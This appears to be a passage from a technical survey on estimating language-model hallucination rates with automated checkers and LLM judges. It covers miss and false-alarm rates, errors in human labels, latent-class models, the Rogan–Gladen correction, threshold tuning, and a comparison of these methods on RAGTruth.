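A checker that splits a sentence into parts and rejects it if any part fails has more chances to raise a false alarm, just as it does with a long response. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* reports that splitting helped when each part had its own evidence and reliable labels. When evidence was gathered only for the whole claim, or the labels for the parts were unreliable, splitting could make no difference or make the results worse. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*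 (2025) notes that the benefit also varies with the checker and the length of the text, so no single degree of splitting is best for every checker.

### When the evidence is missing

Most of these examples assume that the checker has the right evidence. When it has to search for evidence, it may find nothing that supports a true claim. If the report counts every unsupported claim as an error, these failed searches raise F.

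Suppose a checker flags every claim for which its search fails, and searches fail for one claim in five, whether the claim is true or false. When searches succeed, M = 20% and F = 5%. The failed searches raise F to 24%. They also lower M to 16%, because the checker flags some errors it would otherwise have missed. For a generator with a true error rate of 5%, the reported rate would rise from 8.75% to 27%.

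Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*. They wrote claims from 434 tables of economic and social statistics, which average almost 600,000 rows each. Their checker picks a table, writes a database query to extract the relevant figures, and labels the claim as true, false or "not enough information". It labelled 53% of the claims "not enough information". Counting all of those claims as unsupported would give an error rate of at least 53%, even if the checker labelled no claims false.

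Finding the right table was a large part of the problem. The checker was right on 15.5% of claims when it had to choose the table, and on 36.0% when the researchers supplied the correct one. Even 36% is too low to produce a usable count, so better table search alone wouldn't have been enough. The checker also had to extract the right figures and interpret them.

The researchers also asked Qwen3, the language model behind this checker, to judge simple claims from memory, without tables. It called 87% of the true claims false and accepted 9% of the false ones. About 46% of the claims were false, but Qwen3 rejected 89%, an overcount of more than 42 percentage points.

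Missing evidence can also make a checker undercount errors, as ChatGPT did in the *FActScore* tests when it checked biographies from memory. Without evidence, a model relies on its own tendency to accept or reject claims, which varies by model and by kind of claim. Qwen3 was checking precise statistics that it had almost never memorised, while ChatGPT was checking plausible statements about people.

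Even when a search succeeds, the choice of source can affect the measured error rate. On the ordinary Mistral biographies, Jiang and colleagues measured an error rate of 46.0% with FActScore's Wikipedia evidence and 38.3% with SAFE's web searches. The two tools also process claims differently, so the source may not explain the whole gap. *MedScore* (2025) reports that the verification method also greatly changed the scores of medical answers. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence source or the judge moved their scores more than any of the five training methods did. An apparent improvement between two model versions can therefore come entirely from a change in the measurement method.

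### Different generators, different false-alarm rates

These causes can make the same checker err much more on one generator's text than on another's, even on the same task. The clearest example is MARCO, where GPT-4 Turbo raised far more false alarms on Llama-2-70B's answers than on GPT-4's.

Godbole and Jia don't give F for each generator, but the human and predicted error rates limit what it can be. Rearranging the formula for the predicted rate gives

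F = (r − e(1 − M)) / (1 − e)

M is unknown but must lie between 0 and 1. The lower limit of F is (r − e)/(1 − e), if the checker caught every error (M = 0), and the upper limit is r/(1 − e), if it caught none (M = 1). For Llama-2-70B, with r = 21.0% and e = 3.6%, the lower limit is 17.4/96.4, or 18%. For GPT-4, with r = 3.2% and e = 0.6%, the upper limit is 3.2/99.4, or 3.2%.

The table gives these limits for all six generators and two checkers.

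| Generator | People reject | F of GPT-4 Turbo | F of Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6% | 2.6–3.2% | 3.7–4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9% | 4.7–6.6% | 6.2–8.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.6% | 18.0–21.8% | 23.4–27.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 7.0% | 17.0–24.5% | 18.8–26.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.0% | 21.3–28.8% | 22.2–29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.4% | 16.4–25.5% | 16.9–26.1% |

The ranges for the two OpenAI models don't overlap with those for the other four. Whatever their miss rates, both checkers raised false alarms at least twice as often on the open models' answers as on the OpenAI models'. GPT-4 Turbo's average false-alarm rate (F) on MARCO, 16.9%, would be far too high for GPT-4's answers and too low for Llama-2-70B's. This is a problem for any correction that uses an F measured on another generator's answers.

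The limits don't identify the cause. The open models may have paraphrased more or added background that the retrieved passages didn't contain. The annotators may also have overlooked some unsupported claims.

Generators also differ in how often they decline to answer, and scoring rules treat refusals differently. Kulkarni and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models often declined. A measure of similarity to the source text scored these replies poorly, while Critic and GPT-4 scored them well. Min and colleagues leave refusals out of FActScore. Amatya and colleagues give a response with no claims a precision of zero, or an error rate of 100%. If a generator declines 20 of 100 prompts and 10% of the claims in each of its other answers are wrong, its average error rate is 10% when refusals are left out and 28% when they are given a precision of zero.

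### Do judges favour their own family?

A preference for text from its own family of models can't fully explain GPT-4 Turbo's low false-alarm rate (F) on GPT-4's answers, because Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which isn't an OpenAI model, shows the same pattern. The lower limit of F is higher on Llama-2-70B's answers than on GPT-4's by about 20 points for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and about 15 points for GPT-4 Turbo. MiniCheck-RoBERTa's F is also at most 6.7% on GPT-4's answers and at least 29.8% on Llama-2-70B's, but it isn't a fully independent comparison because GPT-4 wrote much of its training data.

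On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 62.1% of the claims in one set of GPT-4's answers, while people rejected 27.4%. If GPT-4 Turbo is biased toward GPT-4's writing, other causes of error outweighed that bias on this set.

Devasier and colleagues had Qwen3 write claims from table data and then judge them. They added Llama 3.3 as a second judge because earlier research had found that models favour their own family. Each judge checked about 104,000 claims against the data. Qwen3 accepted 89.3% of its own claims and Llama 3.3 accepted 90.4%, so Qwen3 was slightly stricter. This is weak evidence against self-preference, because the researchers had changed Llama 3.3's prompt to allow for rounding, and most of the claims that Qwen3 called false differed from the data only by rounding. People checked only 317 of the claims, too few to show which judge's count was closer to a human one across the whole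 set.

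## Errors and disagreement in the human labels

Every bias figure so far compares a checker's count with a human one, and people make mistakes too. Let e be the error rate according to the annotators, as before, and e* the rate that perfect labels would give. Then

r − e = (r − e*) − (e − e*)

The measured bias is the checker's own bias minus the annotators' own bias.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong. A perfect checker flags all 100 and nothing else, while the annotators miss 30 of them and make no other mistakes. The checker's rate is 10% and the annotators' is 7%, so the checker appears to overcount by three points. Its measured false-alarm rate is 30 out of 930, or 3.2%, although it raised no false alarms. A correction based on the assumption that the human labels are true would change the correct rate of 10% to 7%. If the checker also missed 30 errors, its measured bias would be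 zero, even though both rates were three points too low.

M and F measured this way describe the checker's agreement with the annotator rather than its correctness. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about LLM judges in general.

### How often annotators are wrong

In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues compared their checker, SAFE, with the human labels from *FActScore*. SAFE agreed with the annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. Wei and colleagues re-annotated 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76 and the annotators in 19. Neither was right in the other five, which is possible because there were three labels. If those 100 cases are typical, the annotators were wrong on at least 23% of all the facts and SAFE on at least 7%.

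But the comparison favoured SAFE. The original annotators relied on Wikipedia, while the re-annotators could search the whole web, as SAFE does. If Wikipedia didn't mention a true fact, the original annotators were right under their own rule to label it "not supported", but the re-annotation counted that label as an error. The 76% also doesn't show how far off the human count was.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) estimated how often the original labels were wrong in four datasets from the TRUE collection. They had a group of language models label 160 texts from each dataset. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two experts labelled the text again without seeing either answer. Judged by the experts' labels, 6.2% of the original labels were wrong in the paraphrase dataset, 8.1% in the fact-checking claims, 16.9% in the summaries and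 21.2% in the dialogues.

These errors had made some checkers look less accurate than they were. With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. But the accuracy of a small model trained on the original data fell from 76% to 73%, plausibly because it had learned the annotators' habits along with the task.

The effect on the human count was much smaller. On average, about 13% of the labels were wrong. Of those, 58% should have been "consistent" and 42% "inconsistent", so the mistakes mostly cancelled out and the original inconsistency rate was only about two percentage points too high.

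Less careful annotators were much further off, and in the other direction. Nahum and colleagues also paid crowd workers with minimal qualifications to label 400 of the texts, with three workers per text. By majority vote, the workers judged about 24% of the texts inconsistent, compared with roughly 63% in the original labels. Of the texts that all three workers judged consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. A checker that matched the original count would appear to overcount by almost 40 percentage points if it were measured against these workers' labels.

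Experts overlook errors too. When the two experts discussed the texts they had disagreed on, 69.3% of the resulting label changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one expert had noticed something the other had missed.

### Adjudicated labels can move the count either way

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check news summaries from two older benchmarks, 235 from QAGS-C and 1,600 from SummEval. The two models and the original label did not all agree on 41 of the QAGS-C summaries and 242 of the SummEval ones. Two adjudicators reviewed all 41 from QAGS-C and the first 100 of the 242 from SummEval. They saw the original label, each model's reason and the words it had flagged. If they still disagreed after discussing a case, the majority verdict among the two adjudicators, the two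 models and the original label decided it.

The error rate rose from 51.9% to 56.2% on QAGS-C and from 18.4% to 20.5% on SummEval. The SummEval increase appears to reflect label changes in only the 100 reviewed cases, which added a net 34 hallucinated summaries. If reviewing the other 142 cases added hallucinated summaries at the same rate, the error rate would be about 23.5%.

The paper's breakdown of the 41 QAGS-C cases is detailed enough to work out each model's bias before and after the review.

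| Reference labels | Human error rate | GPT-5 mini's rate | Its bias in points | Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate | Its bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.9% | 47.2% | −4.7 | 53.2% | +1.3 |
| Adjudicated | 56.2% | 47.2% | −8.9 | 53.2% | −3.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash went from slightly overcounting to undercounting, although its own labels did not change. GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2%, but its bias nearly doubled because its count was already below the human count, which then went up.

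In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found a change in the opposite direction. The share of unsupported claims fell from 50% to 44% after they corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous claims. They started with 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and had four language models check them. Where a model contradicted the label, other model judges screened its reasoning, and people reviewed the 344 claims that passed. The reviewers found that the label was wrong for 117 claims, the claim was ambiguous in 159 cases, and the models were wrong on the remaining 68.

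The change was largest on AggreFact-CNN, where the number of summaries labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 and the number labelled supported rose from 47 to 62. Annotator errors may therefore explain part of GPT-4 Turbo's 71.2% miss rate on that dataset, since passing a summary that people wrongly rejected counts as a miss.

The choice of models may help explain why the two reviews moved the count in opposite directions. In both, people looked at a label only if a model disagreed with it. Lenient models disagree mostly with "unsupported" labels, so a review can mainly find labels that were too strict, while strict models disagree mostly with "supported" labels, which leads reviewers to overlooked errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash was strict. Of the 100 reviewed SummEval cases, it alone flagged the summary in 25 and it alone passed the summary in only 2.

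### Claims with no clear answer

Some disagreements come from ambiguous items rather than mistakes. In one ambiguous item that Seo and colleagues found, the label depends on whether the reader knows that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Others depend on whether 1,000 is an acceptable way to report 1,000.3, or on a document that gives only part of a person's name. The reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the cases they examined.

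The error rate for the collection would be 39.6% if all 159 ambiguous claims counted as supported, and 48.7% if they all counted as unsupported. A bias of a few points measured on such a set could come entirely from how the annotators treated these claims. The set isn't typical, though, because Seo and colleagues had filtered and balanced the claims, and they warn against applying their figures to the full datasets.

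The rule for combining several people's labels can matter even more. In the version of SummEval that Atasoy and colleagues used, a summary counts as hallucinated if any of three experts gives it less than full marks for consistency. QAGS-C takes a majority vote on each sentence. Suppose 10% of claims are wrong, and three annotators each independently overlook 30% of errors and wrongly reject 5% of correct claims. The measured error rate is 8.5% under a majority vote and 22.6% if a single rejection is enough to count a claim as wrong.

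Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, use another rule for their Japanese benchmark. If one annotator finds evidence for or against a claim and the others find none, they keep the label with evidence. They also fix the date at which each claim has to be true, because the answers to 46% of their questions can change, and they list in advance the websites that count as evidence. When two more people relabelled 50 of the claims, both matched the benchmark's label on 94%. But they received the passage that the first annotators had used, so the 94% doesn't measure whether they would have found the same evidence.

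Readers often can't tell how reliable a study's human labels are. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 27 gave no figure for agreement between annotators, 18 gave no annotation guidelines and five did not define hallucination. Only two reported low agreement, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers who got poor agreement may not have reported it.

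Even careful annotators disagree. When three people labelled 80 synthetic claims for *MiniCheck*, each matched the group's later consensus only 85% to 88% of the time on average. Their individual error rates were therefore 12% to 15%, larger than many of the biases that researchers try to measure.

### Reviewers who see the model's answer

Adjudicators who read a model's reasoning may adopt its answer even when it is wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* with 80 crowd workers who judged difficult claims. On claims where ChatGPT's explanation reached the wrong verdict, workers who read the explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for workers with no help and 54% for those who read Wikipedia passages instead.

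Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge a model's answers to science problems too hard for them to solve. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the correct ones and about 54% of the wrong ones. An explanation arguing for the answer raised these rates to 75% and 58%. When participants saw arguments on both sides, the rates were 68% and 47%, so showing both sides made people better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Each group had only 25 participants.

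Suggested labels can also change a total directly. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had people tag interview excerpts by theme, with or without suggestions from a language model. They applied one theme to 4 of 200 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with them. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when scored against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Tagging themes is more subjective than checking facts, so the effect on factuality labels may be smaller.

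Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators may have been influenced in this way. They agreed with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both models flagged a summary that the original label had passed, but in only 27 of the 40 where both models passed a summary that the label had rejected. The models may have been right about nearly every error they both found, but a quoted phrase with a reason attached is also hard to dismiss. This influence can't explain all label errors, because Nahum and colleagues' experts saw neither answer and still found many.

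Hiding the models' answers doesn't help with mistakes that the models and the annotators share. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong. The annotators miss 30 of them, the checker misses 20, and 15 of these are missed by both. Neither raises a false alarm. A flawless review of the disagreements finds the 15 errors that only the annotators missed, so the human count rises from 7% to 8.5%. The 15 errors that both missed are never reviewed, because the annotators and the checker agree on them. The checker's measured miss rate is therefore 5 out of 85, or 6%, instead of the true 20%, and its measured bias is −0.5 percentage points instead of −2.

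Medical researchers call this method discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to assess tests without a perfect reference, reports that experts typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. Reviewing a random sample of the labels that everyone agreed on would catch some of the shared mistakes.

### Estimating the rate without a perfect reference

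Latent-class models treat the truth about each claim as unknown and estimate it from the agreement among several raters, who can be people, checkers or both. In the version that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, each rater has a separate M and F. The method finds the true error rate and the values of M and F for each rater that make the observed labels most probable.

With three raters there are seven unknowns: three miss rates, three false-alarm rates and the error rate. Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, whose shares add up to 100%, so the data give seven independent numbers, just enough to solve for the unknowns. Two raters give only three numbers for five unknowns. Hui and Walter (1980) solved this by having the same two raters label two groups of items with different error rates. That gives six numbers for six unknowns, provided that each rater's miss rate and false-alarm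 rate are the same in both groups. This condition is hard for checkers to meet, because the same checker can have very different false-alarm rates on two generators' text.

Both methods also assume that the raters' mistakes are independent given the truth, so when a claim is wrong, one rater missing the error doesn't make another more likely to miss it. Suppose three raters check 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong, and all three miss the same 30 errors but make no other mistakes. Because their labels agree perfectly, the model estimates that all three make no mistakes and that the error rate is 7%, when it is actually 10%.

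Language models probably violate this assumption, since they share training data and are often trained on one another's output. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without this assumption or some other restriction, the labels are compatible with any error rate from 0% to 100%. Adding more models doesn't help. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) proposes a model for repeated, correlated judgments by a single LLM. But if the LLM marks an incorrect claim as correct every time, repetition alone can't distinguish it from a claim that is correct.

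Ambiguous claims cause a further problem, because the models assume that every claim belongs to one of a few fixed classes. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when quality is really a matter of degree, the Dawid–Skene estimate converges to the best-fitting set of classes, which leaves an error that labeling more items can't remove.

Chen and colleagues show that limits on a checker's M and F from outside evidence still give a range for the true rate, even if mistakes are not independent. If M and F are the highest values that the evidence allows, the range is

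(r − F)/(1 − F) ≤ e* ≤ r/(1 − M)

If a checker reports a hallucination rate of 10%, misses at most 20% of errors and wrongly flags at most 5% of correct claims, the true rate lies between 5.3% and 12.5%. These limits on the checker's errors must hold for the text being checked, and establishing them requires labels more reliable than the ones in doubt.

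## Correcting the count with known error rates or a moved threshold

If a team knows the values of M and F, and not just upper limits for them, the range shrinks to a single number. The predicted rate depends on the true rate through r = F + J × e, so subtracting F and dividing by J gives

e = (r − F)/(1 − M − F)

Suppose a checker with M = 20% and F = 5% flags 875 of 10,000 claims, or 8.75%, when the true hallucination rate is 5%. The correction gives (8.75% − 5%)/0.75 = 5%, which matches the true rate.

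Rogan and Gladen derived the formula for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. They also argued that a procedure counts as a test only if it detects disease better than chance, which here means J is above zero. If J is zero, the count contains no information about e and the formula divides by zero. Forman later used the same correction for text classifiers under the name "adjusted counts".

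The correction has no effect at the break-even rate and a larger effect further from it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two peer reviewers had made the same criticism. The judge missed 12.9% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others, so its break-even rate was about 20%. For pairs of AI reviewers, the raw rate was around 20%, and the correction moved it by less than a point. The judge matched only 5% to 8% of pairs that included a human reviewer. With these error rates, the formula lowers 5% to 2.1% and 8% to 5.7%.

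Some checkers use more than two labels, such as OpenAI's "true", "false" and "unsure". For these, Lee and colleagues tabulate how often each true label receives each checker label, then invert the table as a matrix instead of dividing by J. In a simulation with six grades for conference papers, the judge put 312 of 1,000 papers in a grade whose true count was 250. The correction brought this down to 265, but the corrected figure varied about five times as much from run to run as the uncorrected one.

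### When M or F is slightly wrong

In practice M and F are estimates, and when errors are rare, a small mistake in F changes the corrected rate a lot. In the example with r = 8.75%, using 3% for F instead of 5% gives a corrected rate of 7.5%, and using 8% gives 1%. Mistakes in M matter far less, since using 10% or 30% for M instead of 20% gives 4.4% or 5.8%.

Differentiating the formula shows why. Overstating F by one point lowers the corrected rate by about (1 − e)/J points, which is 1.27 points here. Overstating M by one point raises it by about e/J points, which is 0.07 points here.

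M becomes important when J is small. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge caught only 18% to 22% of the defects in conversations with agents that carry out transactions. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% (with M = 78% and F = 5%) to 56% (with M = 82% and F = 0). In one part of the study the judge flagged nothing, and no correction can help there, because the conversations may have had no defects or the judge may have missed them all.

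M and F also need the same weighting as the count. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) estimates how much of what people see on a platform breaks its rules, so a widely seen post counts for more. If widely seen posts are harder to judge, M and F from an unweighted sample will give the wrong correction. The same problem can arise when a hallucination rate is averaged over responses, because a claim in a short response then counts for more than a claim in a long one.

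### Estimates below zero

The corrected rate is negative whenever r is smaller than the estimate of F. If the calibration set happens to give an estimate of F = 10% in the example above, the corrected rate is (8.75 − 10)/0.70, or −1.8%. The corrected rate is more than 100% whenever r is larger than 1 − M.

Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, notes that such results are inconsistent with the assumed error rates. For a factuality checker, this means either the calibration sample was too small or the checker behaves differently on the new text.

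The first problem occurred in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used an LLM judge to measure how often recommender models suggest items that aren't in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the human labels included only three out-of-catalogue items, too few to estimate one of the judge's two error rates. Three of the four corrected hallucination rates for that catalogue were negative.

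Many implementations replace a negative estimate with zero. This is sensible arithmetic, but a reader who sees "0%" may think the generator made no errors. A confidence interval shows the uncertainty.

### The confidence interval

The corrected rate contains sampling error from three sources: the new claims, the supported claims in the calibration set and the erroneous claims in the calibration set. Let n, m_s and m_e be the numbers of each. In the notation used here, Lee and colleagues' variance is

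Var(e) = [ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − e)² F(1 − F)/m_s + e² M(1 − M)/m_e ] / J²

Because the variance is divided by J², a weak checker increases all three kinds of sampling error. A J of 0.75 multiplies the variance by 1.8, and GPT-4 Turbo's J of 0.37 on MediaSum multiplies it by about 7.

Running the checker on more text shrinks only the first term. Suppose the calibration set has 100 supported claims and the checker wrongly flags five of them. The 95% margin on F is about ±4.3 points, and the resulting margin on the corrected rate is 1.27 times as large, or about ±5.4 points. A corrected rate of 5% could therefore be anything from zero to about 10%, even if the checker has labelled a million new claims. Reducing the corrected rate's margin to one point would take about 2,900 supported claims, more than the roughly 1,800 random claims people would have to label to measure a 5% rate directly with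 the same margin.

The interval Lee and colleagues recommend includes two adjustments for small samples. It adds one imaginary mistake and one imaginary correct label to each class in the calibration set, and about two flagged and two passed claims to the new text. It also shifts the centre slightly. With the 10,000 claims, 875 of them flagged, and a calibration set with 5 false alarms on 100 supported claims and 20 misses on 100 erroneous ones, the interval runs from 0% to 9.6%. An ordinary interval around the uncorrected count runs from 8.2% to 9.3%, which excludes the true rate of 5%.

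Correcting the count can make it less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner showing that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. In the example, the raw count is 3.75 points too high. With 100 calibration claims of each class, the corrected rate has a root mean squared error of 2.8 points. With 50 of each, the error is 3.9 points, slightly more than that of the raw count, if negative estimates are left as they are.

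Lee and colleagues tested their interval in a simulation with M = 30% and F = 10%. They tried 21 true rates from 0% to 100%, each with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items split equally between the classes, and repeated every setting 10,000 times. The corrected interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every setting. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few true rates, which the formula predicts should be near the break-even rate of 25%. The simulated judge had the same M and F on both sets, so the simulation confirms the statistical method but doesn't test how stable a real judge's error rates are.

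They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, they estimated how often each of six models wins, using 10% of the human votes for calibration. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. The intervals were wide, extending about 9 to 13 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

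The correction sometimes made the ranking of the six models worse. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw win rates matched the full human ranking in 86% of the random splits, but the corrected ones matched it in only 46%. The raw ranking was already good, so the correction mostly added noise. When Lee and colleagues used 40% of the votes for calibration, the corrected ranking was right in 75% of splits and the raw one in 61%. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the correction helped even with 10% of the votes used for calibration, raising the share of splits with a fully correct ranking from zero to 37%.

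Applying the same M and F to every generator leaves their ranking unchanged, because the correction is the same increasing linear function for all of them. Changing the ranking requires separate estimates of M and F for each generator, and therefore more labels.

### Which claims to label

A calibration set needs both supported and erroneous claims, but rarely in equal numbers. Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest when approximately

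m_e/m_s = r/(1 − r) × √(M/F)

The rule assumes that M and F are small. In the example with r = 8.75%, M = 20% and F = 5%, the ratio is about 0.19, so 200 labels should cover about 168 supported claims and 32 erroneous ones. This split reduces the margin on the corrected rate to 4.3 points, from 5.5 with an equal split. Because the rule depends on M and F, Lee and colleagues first label a small pilot set, such as ten claims of each class, and then divide the remaining labels. In their simulation, this produced shorter intervals than an equal split.

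Nobody knows a claim's class before someone labels it, so if 5% of claims are wrong, finding 32 erroneous ones at random takes about 640 labels. Labelling mostly claims that the checker has flagged would find errors faster, but it would make M look too low and F too high, because the sample would contain too many flagged claims of both classes. The team can fix this by weighting each labelled claim to correct for how likely it was to be chosen.

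### Moving the threshold

If the checker returns a score, a team can move the threshold instead of correcting the count. The team runs the checker on the calibration set and picks the threshold at which the number of flagged claims equals the number that people rejected.

Suppose people rejected 20 of 200 calibration claims. The team sorts the claims by the checker's support score and sets the threshold just above the 20th lowest, so the checker flags 20 claims. If 12 of those are wrong, the checker has flagged eight correct claims and missed eight errors, and the two kinds of mistake cancel out in the count. The miss rate M is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and the false-alarm rate F is 8 out of 180, or 4.4%.

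This tuning sets the break-even rate to the calibration set's error rate, here 10%. With the same M and F, the checker would report 7.2% for a generator with a true rate of 5%, and 15.6% for one with a true rate of 20%. Tuning therefore pulls every generator's count towards the calibration rate, while the Rogan–Gladen correction would be exact in this idealised case. But tuning doesn't divide by an uncertain J, so a poor calibration sample adds less error.

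Tuning the threshold for balanced accuracy has a different goal, because balanced accuracy gives M and F equal weight. When only 10% of claims are wrong, a one-point change in F changes the count nine times as much as a one-point change in M. Suppose a stricter threshold on the same 200 claims gives M = 15% and F = 20%. Balanced accuracy rises from 78% to 82.5%, but the checker now flags 17 erroneous claims and 36 supported ones, so the reported error rate is 26.5% instead of 10%.

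### Using the scores directly

Another classical method replaces the threshold with probabilities. The team converts each score into a calibrated probability that the claim is wrong, so that about 30% of the claims given a probability of 30% are wrong. The average of these probabilities is the estimated error rate. Three claims with probabilities of 90%, 30% and 30% count as 1.5 errors, whereas a threshold of 50% would count one.

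The probabilities are accurate only for text with about the same error rate as the calibration set. Suppose half of the calibration claims were wrong, and the checker missed 20% of the wrong claims (M) and flagged 5% of the correct ones (F). A flagged claim then had a 94% chance of being wrong, and a passed claim had a 17% chance. In a new text where 5% of the claims are wrong, the checker would flag 8.75% of them all. Averaging the probabilities would give an estimate of 24%, which is much further from the true rate than the raw count is.

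Marco Saerens and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2002, based on a procedure called expectation-maximisation. It starts with the average probability as a first estimate of the error rate and recalculates every claim's probability as if that were the rate in the new text. To do this, it multiplies the claim's original odds of being wrong by

[e/(1 − e)] / [e₀/(1 − e₀)]

where e₀ is the calibration set's error rate and e is the current estimate. The average of the new probabilities becomes the next estimate, and the steps repeat until it stops changing. In the example, the estimates are 24%, 13%, 9% and 7%, and they eventually settle at 5%.

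When the checker only flags or passes claims, this procedure gives the same estimate as the Rogan–Gladen correction, provided that estimate lies between 0% and 100%. A full range of scores can give it more information to use, but the probabilities must then be well calibrated. The procedure also assumes that erroneous claims have the same distribution of scores in the new text as in the calibration set, and that supported claims do too.

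Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe a related method that estimates e, M and F together by maximum likelihood. The method requires the calibration set to be a random sample of the same text, because it also uses the share of errors that people found in that set.

### A test on RAGTruth

Godbole and Jia tested adjusted counts and both kinds of threshold tuning with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on the four parts of RAGTruth. They used the human labels for one of the six generators to estimate M and F or to choose a threshold, and estimated the error rates of the other five. They limited adjusted counts to between 0% and 100%. They repeated this with each generator as the calibration generator, and the table shows the mean absolute bias over all six runs, in percentage points.

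The last column gives a baseline calculated from the same human error rates without using the checker. It assumes that the other five generators have the same error rate as the calibration generator.

| Dataset | No correction | Adjusted counts | Threshold tuned to match the total | Threshold tuned for balanced accuracy | Calibration generator's rate reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM (news) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 6.9 |
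| Recent News | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| MARCO | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 3.8 |
| Yelp | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 12.3 |

Tuning the threshold to match the total reduced the bias on every dataset and in 23 of the 24 combinations of dataset and calibration generator, while adjusted counts reduced it in only 12 combinations. On MARCO, tuning was barely better than reusing the calibration generator's rate, so most of the improvement there came from the human labels. On Yelp, the tuned count for the worst generator in each turn was still off by 13.1 points on average.

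Adjusted counts failed most when calibrated on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the generator with the fewest errors on CNN/DM. The mean bias rose from 4.5 points to 65.6. The worst estimate was off by 86.5 points for a generator with a true error rate of 13.5%, so the method had put it at 100%. The formula reaches 100% only if r is at least 1 − M. No generator's r was above 17.9%, so the estimate of M must have been at least 82%, although M across all six generators was 36.9%.

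People rejected only 0.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's claims, so the estimate of M depended on a handful of errors. The published figures fit a checker that caught one of six errors. M would then be 83% and J only about 0.15, so each point of r above F would add almost seven points to the corrected rate. For Llama-2-13B, the correction would turn a raw count of 15.7% into 93%, while people rejected 9.6% of its claims.

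Calibrating on a generator with few errors can also seem to work when it doesn't. On MARCO, GPT-4 had the fewest errors, and calibrating on it reduced the mean bias from 16.5 points to 5.6. But the other five generators' true error rates average 5.6%, and the worst bias, 8.4 points, equals the highest of those rates. The method would produce exactly these figures if it estimated 0% for all five. This would happen if the checker missed all of GPT-4's few errors, because J and the corrected rates would then be negative, and the cap would raise the rates to zero.

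Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the generator with the lowest error rate. On CNN/DM, the four generators with error rates of 4.8% or more were much better choices. Adjusted counts calibrated on any of them had a mean bias of 1.8 to 2.4 points, about as low as with tuning.

More errors in the calibration set don't help if F differs between generators. The human and predicted rates imply that F on Yelp was at most 7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and at least 39% for Llama-2-70B. Correcting Llama-2-70B's count with GPT-3.5 Turbo's F would give an error rate of at least 47% for any value of M, but people found 19.5%. On Recent News, adjusted counts did worse than raw counts for all six calibration generators. The raw counts were already within about three points of the human rates on average, so there was little bias to remove.

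Tuning the threshold for balanced accuracy raised the average bias on all four datasets. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the calibration generator on CNN/DM, the mean bias was 37 points. If the calibration set has only six errors, catching one more lowers the miss rate M by 17 points, so balanced accuracy improves even if the stricter threshold wrongly flags another 16% of supported claims.

Matching the total worked much better with the same few errors, and its mean bias was 2.3 points. But it needs a checker that returns a score. Of the three methods, only adjusted counts work for an LLM judge that returns just a label.

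## Correcting the count with a labelled sample of the same outputs

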